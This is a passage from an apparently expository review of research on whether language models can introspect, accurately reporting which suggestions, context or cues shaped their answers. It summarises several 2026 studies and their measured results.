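The definition also leaves out information that changes the answer to something other than what was suggested. If a wrong suggestion prompts the model to correct a mistake it would otherwise have made, the suggestion still counts as non-influential because the final answer doesn't match it.

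Repeated facts would cause a more serious problem, as they do for leave-one-out scores. If two retrieved passages give the same answer, both count as non-influential, so the correct statement is "none" even if the model could not answer if both were removed. Zhou and colleagues avoid this case by using either a single piece of information or several that conflict. They note that finding pieces that matter only jointly would require removing combinations.

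### Predicting the label without looking inside

An accurate statement doesn't show that the model observed how it reached its answer. The model may have learned, for example, that suggestions matter more on obscure questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, it predicted the suggestion's influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement contains further information. That information could be a better estimate of how hard the question is for the model, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model introspects.

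Labels for whether a model favours its memory or its context have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted such labels about themselves. Simple classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. On one set of labels for Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

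A better test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour more accurately than another model can. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their response. Training improved their predictions, even on kinds of prompt that it had not included. But when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on records of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, it predicted Qwen's responses about as well as Qwen did. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in specific situations. The answers had a correlation of 0.24 with what the models did, compared with 0.28 when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general.

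The best evidence that models can learn to report what they rely on comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to report whether removing a cue would change their answers, using labels based on each model's behaviour before the training. They also penalised changes in behaviour, but some occurred anyway. Where the old and new behaviour implied different reports, the trained model's report matched its new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. A model that had only memorised the labels would have matched the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

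Guo and colleagues also altered the model's internal state at many points. Alterations that changed the answer tended to change the report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the report and the answer share much of their computation. But a model could also produce an accurate report by working out, when it writes the report, what it would answer without the cue. It could then predict an influence label without any record of which source it had used the first time.
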